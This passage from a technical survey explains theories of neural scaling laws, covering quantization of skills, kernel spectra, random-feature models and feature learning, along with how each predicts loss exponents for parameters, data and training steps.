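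A minimax rate also describes only the hardest functions in its class. A learner that exploits additional structure in the target can improve faster. *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (2017) proves this for functions built by composing simpler ones. Deep networks learn these functions at nearly the best possible rate, while classical wavelet methods, which add up localized waves, are slower by a power of n. The two learners therefore have different data exponents on the same data. If language has structure of this kind that current models only partly exploit, a new recipe could raise the exponent without violating Stone's limit.

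### How depth can double the exponent for parameters

Stone's limit concerns data and does not restrict how efficiently a network uses its parameters. *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2018) considers functions of d variables that change by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. For these functions, fixed-depth networks with W weights achieve a worst-case error that falls as W^(−1/d). Very deep networks achieve W^(−2/d), the best possible rate for ReLU networks. Greater depth therefore doubles the exponent for squared error from 2/d to 4/d, even though the data stay the same.

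The deep networks achieve this by packing more information into each weight. They first fit the function on coarse cells, as in Sharma and Kaplan's derivation. They then approximate the remaining error in each cell with the closest match from a finite list of detailed shapes. For each cell, the digits of a single weight encode which shape to use, and the deep part of the network decodes them. One weight thus describes the function on many smaller cells, which breaks the assumption in step 2 that every cell needs its own fixed share of parameters.

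Ordinary training is unlikely to find such solutions. Yarotsky proves that any rate above 1/d requires weights that jump when the target function changes slightly, and gradient-based training adjusts weights in small steps. The fastest rate also requires depth to grow almost in proportion to the number of weights. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016) shows that if depth grows much more slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the accuracy, allowing such jumps brings at most a logarithmic improvement. Current language models are far from meeting the conditions for doubling the exponent, but the dimension of the data does not rule those conditions out, because they concern the architecture and the training method.

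## Skills learned in order of frequency: the quantization model

The manifold theory treats a task as a single smooth function, which a network approximates in finer detail as it grows. Other theories treat the task as many separate things to learn, a few common and most rare. A larger model, or one trained on more data, learns more of the rare ones, and the scaling exponent depends on how quickly frequency falls from the most common to the rarest.

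In a typical English text, the most common word occurs about twice as often as the second most common and three times as often as the third. This pattern is Zipf's law, and people now use the name for any list in which frequency falls as a power of rank.

### A learner that only memorizes

In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) looked for the simplest learner whose error falls as a small power of the amount of data, D. The reducible error of a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters typically falls as D^(−1/2) or D^(−1), depending on the measure of error, whereas published experiments had found exponents below 0.5. Hutter conjectured that any explanation of these smaller exponents requires data of unbounded complexity.

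In his model, the data consist of infinitely many kinds of item, each with a fixed label. The learner memorizes every labelled item it meets. It labels familiar items correctly and errs on new ones, so its expected error after D examples is the probability that the next item is new:

Σ θ_i (1 − θ_i)^D

Suppose that the frequency of item i, θ_i, is proportional to i^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive number that describes the data. After D examples, the learner has probably seen every item with a frequency above 1/D, or every item up to a rank of about D^(1/(α+1)). The items beyond rank n have a combined frequency proportional to n^(−α), so the error falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). In Hutter's simulations, the fitted exponents came close to the predicted values of 0.5 for α = 1 and 0.091 for α = 0.1.

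If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank instead, the data exponent is 1, far above what experiments find. In this model, small exponents therefore indicate a long tail of rare items. Random noise in the labels adds a floor and a faster-falling term but leaves the exponent of the Zipf term unchanged.

Hutter also applied the model to the first 20,469 words of a book. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well, but word frequencies correspond to an α near zero, which makes the predicted exponent near zero too. Single words therefore cannot be the items that explain a language model's exponent.

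Hutter called the model "totally unrealistic" for deep learning and did not know whether the relation between α and the data exponent holds outside it. The model's main omission is generalization. If one could sort all inputs in advance into groups of similar cases, each group could be treated as an item. Hutter thought it more plausible that a real learner's grouping depends on how much data it has been trained on, which would alter the exponent.

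### From frequencies to exponents

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replaced the memorized items with skills. Their units are quanta, indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill such as a fact or the ability to continue a sequence of numbers. They proposed three hypotheses:

1. Many prediction tasks break down into discrete quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not. The loss depends on which ones it has learned.
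2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained networks learn the most useful ones first.
3. The frequencies with which prediction uses the quanta follow a power law.

Let p_k be the share of examples on which quantum k is useful, with p_k proportional to k^(−(α+1)). Suppose that each example depends on one quantum, and that learning this quantum lowers the loss on such examples from b to a. A model that has learned the first n quanta still has the higher loss on every example that depends on a later one. Its mean loss is

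L = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ a + constant × n^(−α)

The floor, a, is the irreducible loss. Michaud and colleagues also tried assumptions under which the loss before learning is higher for rare quanta. The scaling exponent stayed the same, though one of these assumptions added a logarithmic correction.

The scaling exponents depend on how many quanta a model can learn with a given amount of each resource.

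| Resource | Assumption | Quanta learned, n | Exponent of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | Every quantum takes up the same number of parameters | proportional to N | α |
| Data, D | Every quantum needs the same number of examples, τ | proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)) | α/(α+1) |
| Training steps, S | The time to learn quantum k is proportional to 1/p_k | proportional to S^(1/(α+1)) | α/(α+1) |

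The exponent for data is smaller than the one for parameters. Doubling the parameters doubles n, but doubling the data increases n by less, because each further quantum is rarer than the last and so takes more data to appear τ times.

If these assumptions hold, changing the recipe alters only the coefficients. The number of parameters per quantum and the number of examples per quantum, τ, both depend on the recipe, but neither appears in the exponents. A recipe that halved τ would have the same effect as doubling the data at every scale. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for randomly drawn data, where the number of times a rare pattern appears varies by chance. In that derivation, the data exponent does not depend on how many times a pattern must appear to be learned.

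### Checking the exponents against each other

Nobody can observe α directly for text, but the table implies a relation that can be tested without doing so. If the parameter exponent is α, the data exponent should be α/(α+1). Havrilla and Liao's error bounds imply the same relation, so measured exponents that fit it would not favour the quantization model over the manifold explanation.

From Kaplan and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.076, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.071, but they measured 0.095. Michaud and colleagues noted that Hoffmann and colleagues' parameter and data exponents are slightly closer to the model's predicted relation than to being equal, but in the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues they are closer to being equal. Michaud and colleagues also plotted pairs of exponents from several other studies and judged them too messy to support or contradict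 the model.

The theory also predicts how the best model size grows with compute. The time to learn the last of N quanta grows as N^(α+1). Compute is proportional to time multiplied by model size, so it grows as N^(α+2), and the optimal N grows as C^(1/(α+2)). With α = 0.34, the predicted exponent is 0.43, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.50. This is a stricter test than comparing α and β, because the fits determine the allocation exponent much more precisely. An α of 0.076 would give an acceptable 0.48, but that value comes from the total loss, and the theory concerns only the loss above the floor.

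### A task made of 500 skills

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task, called multitask sparse parity, with the structure their hypotheses require. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is a 1, and its position selects one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask has its own set of three positions among the other 100 bits, and the correct answer is whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. The network must learn these positions from examples. Subtask i appears with frequency proportional to i^(−1.4), so α is 0.4.

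Each network had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 units. On any one subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. The drops came at different times, roughly from the most frequent subtask to the least, and the loss averaged over all the subtasks fell smoothly. This average was close to a power law in parameters, in data and in training steps.

The exponents matched less well. The predicted exponent for steps was 0.4/1.4, or 0.29, but the measured exponent was about 0.45. Michaud and colleagues traced this to learning times that grew as p_k^(−0.81) instead of p_k^(−1). Using 0.81 in the derivation raises the prediction only to 0.35, less than halfway to the measured value. When they varied α, the parameter exponents were too low for small α and too high for large α. The data exponents were well above the prediction for small α, possibly because the researchers used the point of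 lowest average loss, before the networks had finished learning subtasks. The number of subtasks eventually learned did grow approximately as D^(1/(α+1)). The mechanism therefore works on a task designed for it, but a forecast based on the theoretical step exponent would have been far off.

The derivation assumes that the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to 1/p_k. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derives this from the training dynamics of a simplified model. The model contains the correct answer function for each skill and multiplies it by the product of two trainable numbers, which imitates a two-layer network. Under gradient descent, the strength of each skill follows an S-shaped curve that depends on training time T only through the product p_k × T. A skill that is half as frequent therefore takes exactly twice as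 long to learn, which gives the exponents in the table. Nam and colleagues also derive a compute exponent of α/(α+2), which matches the formula for γ at these values.

They then calibrated the model on a real two-layer network learning one skill, and used it to predict when such a network would learn each of five skills. The predictions were good for training time, amount of data and network width, with some systematic differences. The network took longer to perfect a skill than the model predicted. It also needed more examples of the rarer skills, possibly because it treated a few isolated examples as noise, and it sometimes used its hidden units for a rare skill before a common one.

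*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* also reports an experiment with a transformer on the same task, with α = 0.9. The time at which the transformer began to learn skill k grew as k^1.9, as the theory predicts. The relation between frequency and learning time therefore also held for a different architecture, though only for five non-overlapping skills.

### Looking for quanta in language models

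Text has no known list of skills to count. Michaud and colleagues started by measuring the loss of seven Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, on about 10 million tokens. The loss of the six smallest fell with parameter count with an exponent of 0.083. They left out the largest because it did not fit the trend. They did not subtract a floor, so this exponent describes the total loss. The exponents for training steps were between 0.037 and 0.06, below the 0.077 that the quantization model predicts from a parameter exponent of 0.083.

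If the exponent of 0.083 reflects the frequencies of quanta, those frequencies should fall with rank as k^(−1.083). To test this, Michaud and colleagues tried to find the quanta by comparing gradients. The gradient of the loss on one token shows how each parameter should change to improve that prediction. If a model uses the same internal mechanism to predict two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions. The researchers computed gradients for 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, then clustered the tokens by the angles between their gradients. Many of the clusters made sense. For example, one contained numbers that continued various numerical sequences, so predicting them took the same skill even though the tokens differed.

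The researchers sorted the clusters by size and measured how quickly size fell with rank. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the slope was about −1.24, compared with the expected −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and described the result as very roughly compatible with the theory. On the sparse parity task, the one case with a known answer, the method gave a slope of about −1.1 instead of −1.4, an error of about 0.3.

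This measurement is too imprecise to test the theory. The theory describes the reducible loss, whose parameter exponent is about 0.34 in the Chinchilla fits, which would imply a slope of −1.34. The measured −1.24 is closer to that than to −1.08, but the uncertainty of 0.2 on either side covers both. It corresponds to an α between 0.04 and 0.44, which includes every parameter exponent from Kaplan's to Muennighoff's.

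The choice of tokens is another weakness. A 19-million-parameter model has already learned whatever it uses to predict a token confidently, so the clusters can only contain quanta from near the top of the list. The scaling of larger models depends on the frequencies of quanta that the small model hasn't learned, and those frequencies may not follow the same slope.

### Whether skills have to be discrete

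Michaud and colleagues say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. For most tokens in the Pythia experiments, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping at one. If quanta exist, such tokens must depend on several of them. The researchers call these tokens polygenic, a term from genetics, and call tokens that depend on one quantum monogenic. Allowing for polygenic tokens keeps the hypothesis consistent with the data but makes it hard to refute, because some combination of quanta can produce almost any falling curve. They concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. Even the sudden drops may be noise, since they come from a single training run at each size.

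The losses are also distributed differently than in the artificial task. In sparse parity, losses gather around two values because a network has either solved a subtask or not, but the Pythia losses don't form two such groups. Larger Pythia models predict a growing share of tokens almost perfectly, but most of the average loss comes from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits.

The exponents, however, require only that the loss be a sum of parts with power-law weights and that progress on each part depend on its frequency multiplied by the resource, so skills need not be discrete. In Nam and colleagues' model, every skill improves smoothly, and the exponents are the same as in the discrete version. But without separate quanta to count, it is harder to measure α independently of the loss curve it is supposed to explain.

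### Where the learner enters the derivation

Several steps in the derivation describe the learner rather than the data, and a new architecture or optimizer could change an exponent through any of them.

The parameter exponent equals α only if every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. Halving that number for every quantum changes only the coefficient. To change the exponent, a recipe would have to alter how the number of parameters per quantum varies from common skills to rare ones, for example by building rare skills largely out of parts that common skills already use. Zou and colleagues account for architecture by letting the number of learned patterns grow as N^g, where g is at most 1. The parameter exponent is then gα, where α describes the data and g describes the efficiency of the architecture. Redundant parameters or imperfect training can keep g below 1.

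A measured exponent gives only the product of α and g. An exponent of 0.34 could mean that α is 0.34 and g is 1, or that α is 0.4 and g is 0.85. In the second case, a better architecture could raise the exponent to at most 0.4, the limit set by the data. Zou and colleagues justify g = 1 with theorems showing that the number of arbitrary patterns a network can memorize grows in proportion to its number of parameters. The skills behind language are not arbitrary, and a network that reused parts among them might have an exponent above α.

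Learning in order of frequency is the best policy for a model of limited size if all quanta take up the same capacity and bring the same benefit. Under those conditions, a new recipe that changed the order could only do worse, by using capacity on rare skills while common ones were still missing. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, provides some evidence that networks follow this order outside artificial tasks. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that the positions in its games follow Zipf's law because of the way games branch. Its networks reduced their loss on positions in descending order of frequency, even though the more frequent positions were harder to model.

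In the same experiments, frequency was sometimes a poor guide to usefulness. In some games, larger AlphaZero models play no better than smaller ones, or even worse. Neumann and Gros found that these games have unusual frequency curves, with end-game positions among the most common. The larger models appeared to fit mainly those positions and become less accurate on the more important early ones. Performance may therefore scale differently from the loss, even when the loss scales as the quantization model predicts.

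Plain gradient descent would naturally produce learning times proportional to 1/p_k. A skill that appears in one example in a thousand contributes about a thousandth as much to the average gradient as one that appears in every example, so the network learns it about a thousand times more slowly. If the times grow as p_k^(−s) instead, the exponent for steps becomes α/(s(α+1)). For α = 0.34, reducing s from 1 to 0.5 would double the exponent from 0.25 to 0.51. An optimizer that enlarges the weak gradients of rare skills could lower s. The sparse parity networks, for which s was 0.81, used Adam, which rescales the gradient for each parameter.

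Such a gain cannot continue indefinitely if a network needs examples of a skill to learn it. Each training step in the sparse parity experiment used 20,000 examples, so even the rarest subtask appeared about once per step. With a longer list of subtasks and the same number of examples per step, some quanta would appear only once in many steps. The wait for an example of quantum k would then be proportional to 1/p_k under any optimizer, and the exponent would return to α/(α+1).

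A recipe could avoid this limit only if the model learned rare skills from fewer examples than common ones. The derivation rules this out because it assumes that quanta are independent and that each requires τ examples. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that quanta may instead form a hierarchy in which some build on others. If existing knowledge made the number of examples needed for quantum k proportional to k^(−0.34), then with α = 0.34 the data exponent would rise from 0.25 to 0.34. Recipes plausibly differ in how well they help models transfer knowledge from common cases to rare ones, so independence is the assumption a new recipe is most likely to break.

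The model also treats parameters and data as separate limits, although in practice larger networks learn more from the same data. Zou and colleagues approximate the reducible loss as the largest of the losses that limits on parameters, data and training time would each cause alone. They explain Kaplan and Hoffmann's conflicting advice on model size as optimal under different limits. But Porian and colleagues turned one result into the other just by correcting the counting and tuning, which leaves little of the conflict for different limits to explain.

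### Why the frequencies might follow a power law

The quantization model assumes that the frequencies of quanta follow a power law but does not explain why. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives a power law from percolation theory, which describes how random links join points into clusters.

Brill represents all possible inputs as points on a high-dimensional grid. Two neighbouring points are linked if the same function gives the right answer for both, and each cluster of linked points is one subtask. Brill treats the links as random because a general-purpose learner's input format has no built-in relation to the structure of the task. When links are scarce, the grid contains many separate clusters. Above a critical density of links, one giant cluster dominates.

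At the critical density, the number of clusters of size s falls as a power of s. On any grid with six or more dimensions, that power is −5/2, so the size of the k-th largest cluster is proportional to k^(−2). Each cluster contributes to the loss in proportion to its size, so the clusters behave like a list of quanta. Matching k^(−2) with k^(−(α+1)) gives α = 1.

Each cluster is also a small data manifold with an intrinsic dimension of 4, which the network has to resolve as Sharma and Kaplan describe. The loss on one cluster therefore falls with an exponent of c/4, where c depends on the learner and is typically 4 for ReLU networks. The exponent for model size is approximately the smaller of c/4 and α. If the learner fits clusters so slowly that c/4 is below α, c determines the exponent. Otherwise the cluster sizes determine it, and raising c further changes only the coefficient. ReLU networks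 are at the boundary for model size, since c/4 and α are both 1. For data, the exponent depends on whether c/4 is smaller than α/(α+1), which is 0.5, so the cluster sizes should already determine the exponent for a ReLU network. Above the critical density, the giant cluster dominates and the manifold theory applies.

The predicted exponents of 1 for model size and 0.5 for data are too high for language, where the Chinchilla fits give roughly a third for both. Brill measures model size in independent degrees of freedom and leaves open how their number grows with the number of parameters. Slow growth could explain the low parameter exponent, but not the low data exponent. A link density above the critical value could lower both exponents, because the giant cluster can then have a dimension greater than 4. That dimension depends on the link density, which nobody has measured for text. Brill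 tested the theory on small datasets generated by percolation simulations.

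## Kernel spectra and what happens when features are learned

Nobody has a list of the quanta of text, so researchers using the quantization model have to infer their frequencies indirectly. In kernel regression, a simpler kind of learning, researchers can calculate the corresponding list before training. It consists of patterns called modes, each with an eigenvalue that determines how soon the mode is learned. The scaling exponents depend partly on how fast these eigenvalues fall. Very wide neural networks trained in a certain limit behave like kernel regression, but it is still unknown how much of the theory applies to networks that change their internal representation as they learn.

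### Learning with a fixed measure of similarity

A kernel K(x, x′) is a fixed measure of how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, with weights chosen to fit those examples. An optional penalty on complicated solutions, called the ridge, limits how much the fit follows noise.

A kernel is equivalent to a sum over modes:

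K(x, x′) = Σ λ_i φ_i(x) φ_i(x′)

The modes φ_i are functions of the input that are uncorrelated over the data, and the eigenvalues λ_i are listed in decreasing order. If the data lie evenly around a circle and similarity depends only on the angle between two points, the modes are waves, and their eigenvalues typically shrink as frequency increases. The target function is a sum of these modes, and its power in mode i, P_i, is the square of its coefficient on that mode.

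Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived how much error remains in each mode after training. Up to a factor common to all modes, it is

P_i / (1 + λ_i/κ)^2

where κ is a threshold that falls as the number of examples, D, grows. A mode whose eigenvalue is ten times κ retains less than 1 percent of its error, while one whose eigenvalue is a tenth of κ retains 83 percent. The learner therefore acquires modes in order of eigenvalue, even if a later mode matters more to the target.

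The neural tangent kernel links kernel regression to neural networks. Under this kernel, two inputs are similar if small changes to the network's parameters affect the outputs for both in similar ways. The kernel normally changes during training. In an infinitely wide network with a suitable initialization, it stays almost fixed, and training by gradient descent until the error on the examples is zero gives the same result as kernel regression without a ridge. Researchers call this the lazy regime. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan tested their formula on networks of finite width, including a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units on synthetic data and another network on 8,000 images of handwritten digits. The predicted and measured errors agreed closely.

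### From a spectrum to an exponent

Suppose the eigenvalues fall as i^(−(1+a)), with a > 0, and the target's power falls in the same way. Bahri and colleagues derive the exponent for this case as follows.

1. The threshold κ settles where the number of modes above it is proportional to D. Roughly, D examples teach the first D modes.
2. The remaining error is the target's power in all later modes, which is the sum of i^(−(1+a)) over i > D.
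3. Replacing the sum with an integral gives D^(−a)/a.

The loss therefore falls with exponent a, the spectrum's exponent minus 1. For example, if a is 0.5, the modes beyond the first 100 hold just under 8 percent of the target's power, and those beyond the first 10,000 hold just under 0.8 percent, so a hundred times as many examples cut the error tenfold. Bahri and colleagues measured the spectra of random fully connected networks on images of handwritten digits. The spectra were close to power laws, and the loss exponents were close to those the spectra implied.

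### How the target is spread over the modes

The target's power and the eigenvalues generally fall at different rates, and Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019) found in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* that the data exponent depends on both. In the version by Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, the eigenvalues fall as i^(−b) and the target's power as i^(−(1+a)). Without a ridge, the data exponent is the smaller of a and 2b. The unlearned tail contributes an error of D^(−a), as before. The modes already learned retain a little error, which falls as D^(−2b). This error dominates only if almost all of the target's power is in the first few modes.

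The exponent for training steps follows a different rule. According to *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (Kramp, Lindner and Helias, 2026), a mode's eigenvalue multiplied by the amount of data determines how fast gradient descent learns that mode. With plentiful data, t steps are enough to learn the modes with eigenvalues above about 1/t, which are the first t^(1/b) modes. The loss then falls as t^(−a/b).

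| Eigenvalue decay, b | Target decay, a | Data exponent, no ridge | Data exponent, fixed ridge | Step exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |

The top two rows describe two kernels with the same modes in the same order but eigenvalues that decay at different rates. Their data exponents are equal, because in both cases the model learns roughly D modes from D examples, but the steeper kernel's step exponent is half as large. A change of recipe that altered only the eigenvalues would therefore change the step exponent but not the data exponent.

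The ridge, which is part of the training recipe, also affects the data exponent. If its strength stays fixed as the dataset grows, the exponent in the first row drops from 0.5 to 0.33, even though the data and kernel are the same.

All of these results describe large datasets. *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias*, a study of how groups of neurons represent stimuli, shows that the tail of the spectrum is a poor predictor of performance on few examples. The study attributes that performance to the top eigenvalues and to how well the top modes match the task. *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) likewise treats the match between task and kernel as separate from the spectrum.

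### Smoothness and dimension

The spectrum connects this theory to the dimension of the data manifold. Bahri and colleagues use the classic result that if a kernel on a d-dimensional space has t continuous derivatives, its eigenvalues fall at least as fast as n^(−(1+t/d)).

Their example is a torus, the d-dimensional version of a circle, where the modes are waves with a whole-number frequency in each direction. There are about n^d waves with frequencies up to n, so the wave of rank R has a frequency of about R^(1/d). Each derivative multiplies a wave by its frequency, so a kernel with t derivatives must have coefficients that fall at least as fast as n^(−(d+t)), which is R^(−(1+t/d)) in terms of rank.

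If the eigenvalues fall no faster than the bound requires, and the target's power falls at the same rate, the loss exponent a equals t/d. With four derivatives (t = 4), this is the 4/d of the manifold theory. If d = 12, for instance, the eigenvalues fall as n^(−4/3) and the loss exponent is 1/3. The dimension d comes from the data, but t depends on the network, as does the degree of the polynomial pieces in Sharma and Kaplan's formula.

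### Random features and the matching roles of parameters and data

Because a kernel machine has no obvious number of parameters, theorists study model size with random-feature models, which compute N fixed, random functions of the input and train only the weights that combine them. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) solves such a model together with a model of the data. Each input comes from a large latent space of hidden variables whose variances follow a power law. A teacher model assigns the correct outputs, and a student model fits them by regression on N random features and D examples.

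Parameters and data play matching roles in this model. N features give the student access to N directions in the latent space, and D examples provide information about D directions. The loss is limited by the smaller of N and D and falls as a power of that number, with the same exponent in either case. The correspondence is even closer in Bahri and colleagues' linear model, where exchanging random features for random training points turns one formula for the loss into the other. Maloney and colleagues conclude that, with suitable regularization, it is best to increase N and D in proportion.

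This agrees with the Chinchilla results, where model size and data should also grow at about the same rate and the two corrected exponents are nearly equal. The comparison is loose because the student in the solvable model fits its examples perfectly, as if compute were unlimited. A language model usually sees most of its tokens once, so D also measures how long it trained. Maloney and colleagues warn that their conclusion may not apply in the same way to models that learn representations.

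The model also explains why nonlinear features are needed. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the covariance matrix of the raw images has at most 3,072 eigenvalues, and linear regression on the pixels cannot use more than 3,072 parameters. Nonlinear features extend the power law to many more eigenvalues, and Maloney and colleagues suggest that architectures differ in how well they do this.

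A power law can continue only while there are modes left to learn. If N or D exceeds the size of the latent space, the scaling law breaks down. Maloney and colleagues saw no sign of this in experiments with language models, and nobody knows the size of the latent space for text. For the scaling law to hold, the latent space must be much larger than both N and D. This is possible even if the data lie on a low-dimensional manifold, since a function on a circle, which has one dimension, can contain infinitely many waves.

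### Whether the spectrum belongs to the data

The eigenvalues depend on the distribution of the inputs and on the kernel, and the neural tangent kernel depends on the architecture. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2025) shows the separate effects of the target and the architecture in a family of networks whose inputs lie on a circle. The target is a sum of waves whose coefficients fall as k^(−q), which gives a = 2q − 1. The activation function is a ReLU raised to a power m, which gives eigenvalues that fall as k^(−2m), so b = 2m. On the same data and target, with q = 1.4, the step exponent of a lazy network is 0.9 for an ordinary ReLU and 0.45 for a squared one. The exponent for model size is 1.8 for both, because it depends on a alone unless a exceeds 2b.

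A stronger claim for the data comes from a proof about random layers. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, consider Gaussian inputs whose covariance eigenvalues fall as j^(−b), with b above 1. They multiply the inputs by a random matrix and apply a polynomial activation of degree p. For nearly all ranks, the eigenvalues of the output are of order

(log^(p−1)(j+1) / j)^b

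The layer therefore preserves the exponent b, apart from a logarithmic correction. The proof requires the input to have enough dimensions, but far fewer than the output if p is large. In simulations, ReLU layers and non-Gaussian inputs gave similar results.

The logarithm matters at realistic sizes. For inputs with b = 1.31, Paquette and colleagues fitted slopes of 1.06 to 1.17 over ranks 11 to 200 after a single layer with a quadratic or cubic activation. If the target's power followed the eigenvalues, the loss exponent would be the slope minus 1, so a forecaster would predict 0.06 to 0.17 instead of 0.31, a much larger relative error than the one in the slope.

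The proof covers random layers, and training changes the spectrum further. Paquette and colleagues passed CIFAR-10 images through three networks and measured the spectrum at the last hidden layer after training.

| Where measured | Slope of the spectrum | Slope minus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input images | 1.35 | 0.35 |
| Residual network (ResNet-20) | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| Plain convolutional network | 1.46 | 0.46 |
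| Fully connected network | 1.53 | 0.53 |

Paquette and colleagues note that this drift is no larger than the logarithmic corrections for one layer, so all three networks could have the same exponent. Over the range they measured, however, the values in the last column differ by about a third between architectures. The proof supports a common origin in the data, but it is not enough to predict a particular trained network's exponent from the spectrum of its inputs.

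### When training changes the features

Practical networks change their features during training, and Bahri and colleagues noted that trained features scale noticeably better than random ones. The 2025 model by Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan explains one way this can happen. It starts with the features of a randomly initialized network and trains two sets of weights, one that combines the features and one that reshapes them. A single setting controls how fast the features change, and when it is zero, the model reduces to random features.

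The effect depends on the difficulty of the task, which they measure by a/b. A task is hard if a is less than b, so that the target has too much power in modes with small eigenvalues. It is then outside the set of functions that the initial kernel can represent with finite weights. The step exponent improves on such tasks through a feedback loop:

1. The weights that combine the features keep growing, because no finite weights fit the target.
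2. Larger weights cause larger changes to the features, which strengthens the kernel. If the loss falls as t^(−χ), the strength of the kernel grows as t^(1−χ).
3. A stronger kernel learns faster, so t steps achieve as much as about t^(2−χ) steps with the initial kernel.
4. The loss therefore falls as t^(−(a/b)(2−χ)). This has to equal t^(−χ), which gives χ = 2a/(a+b).

For very hard tasks, this is nearly twice the lazy exponent of a/b. For easy tasks, where a is greater than b, the weights settle and the exponent stays the same, so feature learning can lower the loss only by changing the coefficient. Most real datasets appear to be hard by this definition.

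With a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, the step exponent rises from 0.33 to 0.5, and the compute exponent rises from a/(b+1), or 0.20, to 2a/(a+b+2), or 0.25. If a lazy network and a feature-learning one performed equally at some compute budget, and the lazy network's budget then grew a millionfold, the feature-learning network would need about 16 times less compute to match it.

The exponent for model size does not change, because the model's features can only be combinations of the N features present at the start. Without this restriction, even a model with a single feature could fit the whole target. The result therefore gives no evidence that feature learning leaves this exponent unchanged in real networks.

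The experiments tested the step exponent in nonlinear networks. On the circle, four-layer networks closely followed the predicted exponents for both hard and easy targets, and also when the activation function changed for a fixed target. Convolutional networks were trained to classify an enlarged set of a million handwritten digits, for which a/b was 0.30, and their loss followed the predicted exponent of about 0.46. On five million CIFAR-style images, a/b was 0.075 and the predicted exponent was about 0.14. Residual networks followed it at first and later improved faster than predicted.

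In these experiments, the initial kernel was often enough to predict how a feature-learning network would scale. The model also predicts that an architecture with a higher exponent in the lazy regime keeps its advantage when features are learned. If that held generally, researchers could rank unfamiliar architectures by calculation before training them. Bordelon and colleagues say this prediction needs more testing. The CIFAR results show that calculating the exponent from the initial kernel can underestimate it. Their theory covers only plain stochastic gradient descent with squared error, and optimizers designed for power-law spectra can raise exponents further.

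Assuming b = 1 + a, as Bahri and colleagues do, allows a rough comparison with language models. The corrected Chinchilla exponent for parameters, 0.348, then implies an exponent for training length of 0.26 with fixed features and 0.41 with learned ones. The Chinchilla data exponents, 0.28 and 0.37, fall between these values. The Chinchilla models used a different loss and a different kind of optimizer, so this is only a plausibility check and cannot show which regime applies.

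### Power laws from the target alone

Other models show that a network can obtain a power law even when its inputs have none. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies two simple two-layer networks trained on inputs that vary equally in all d directions, so no direction stands out before training. But the target depends strongly on a few directions and weakly on the rest, with the strength of the i-th direction falling as i^(−g).

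The network detects a direction once its strength exceeds the noise in the examples. Let n be the effective number of examples, which is the actual number for one network and the actual number divided by d for the other. The network then detects about n^(1/(2g)) directions. The error is the sum of the squared strengths of the remaining directions, which falls as n^(−(1−1/(2g))). For g = 1, the exponent is 0.5. Since the target's power falls as i^(−(1+a)) with a = 2g − 1, the exponent equals a/(1+a), the same as for data in the quantization model.

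Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, determines whether the network achieves this rate. If the penalty is tuned for each dataset size, the network matches the best exponent any method could reach. If the penalty is weak, the error falls, then rises as the network fits noise, and peaks when n is close to d. If the penalty is strong and fixed, the error over a range of dataset sizes is higher but falls with twice the exponent (1 for g = 1), until it meets the curve for the tuned penalty. A badly regularized network can thus appear to scale faster than a well regularized one, much as Porian and colleagues' untuned language models did.

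These results support the view that the data limit the exponent and that the recipe determines how close a learner comes to the limit. The derivation extends equations beyond their proven range, although simulations with d from 100 to 800 agreed well. Defilippis and colleagues also analyse only the best possible fit, not the training process.

Two papers do follow the learning process. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) describes a minimal model that learns each feature suddenly. When the features' growth rates and their contributions to the target follow power laws, the sudden drops in error add up to a smooth power law with a predictable exponent. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) finds that a two-layer network learns features one after another, and that this explains both the plateaus in its error and its scaling laws. Both papers bring the theory closer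 to the quantization model, with features in place of skills.

Experiments on deeper networks suggest that the form of a scaling law is more robust than its exponents. D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri (2026), in *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves*, plotted the test error of image classifiers against a measure of the size of their weights, which grows during training. Convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers all followed the same kind of power law, as did networks trained with other algorithms and regularization, but the exponents depended on those choices.

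### Whether this describes language models

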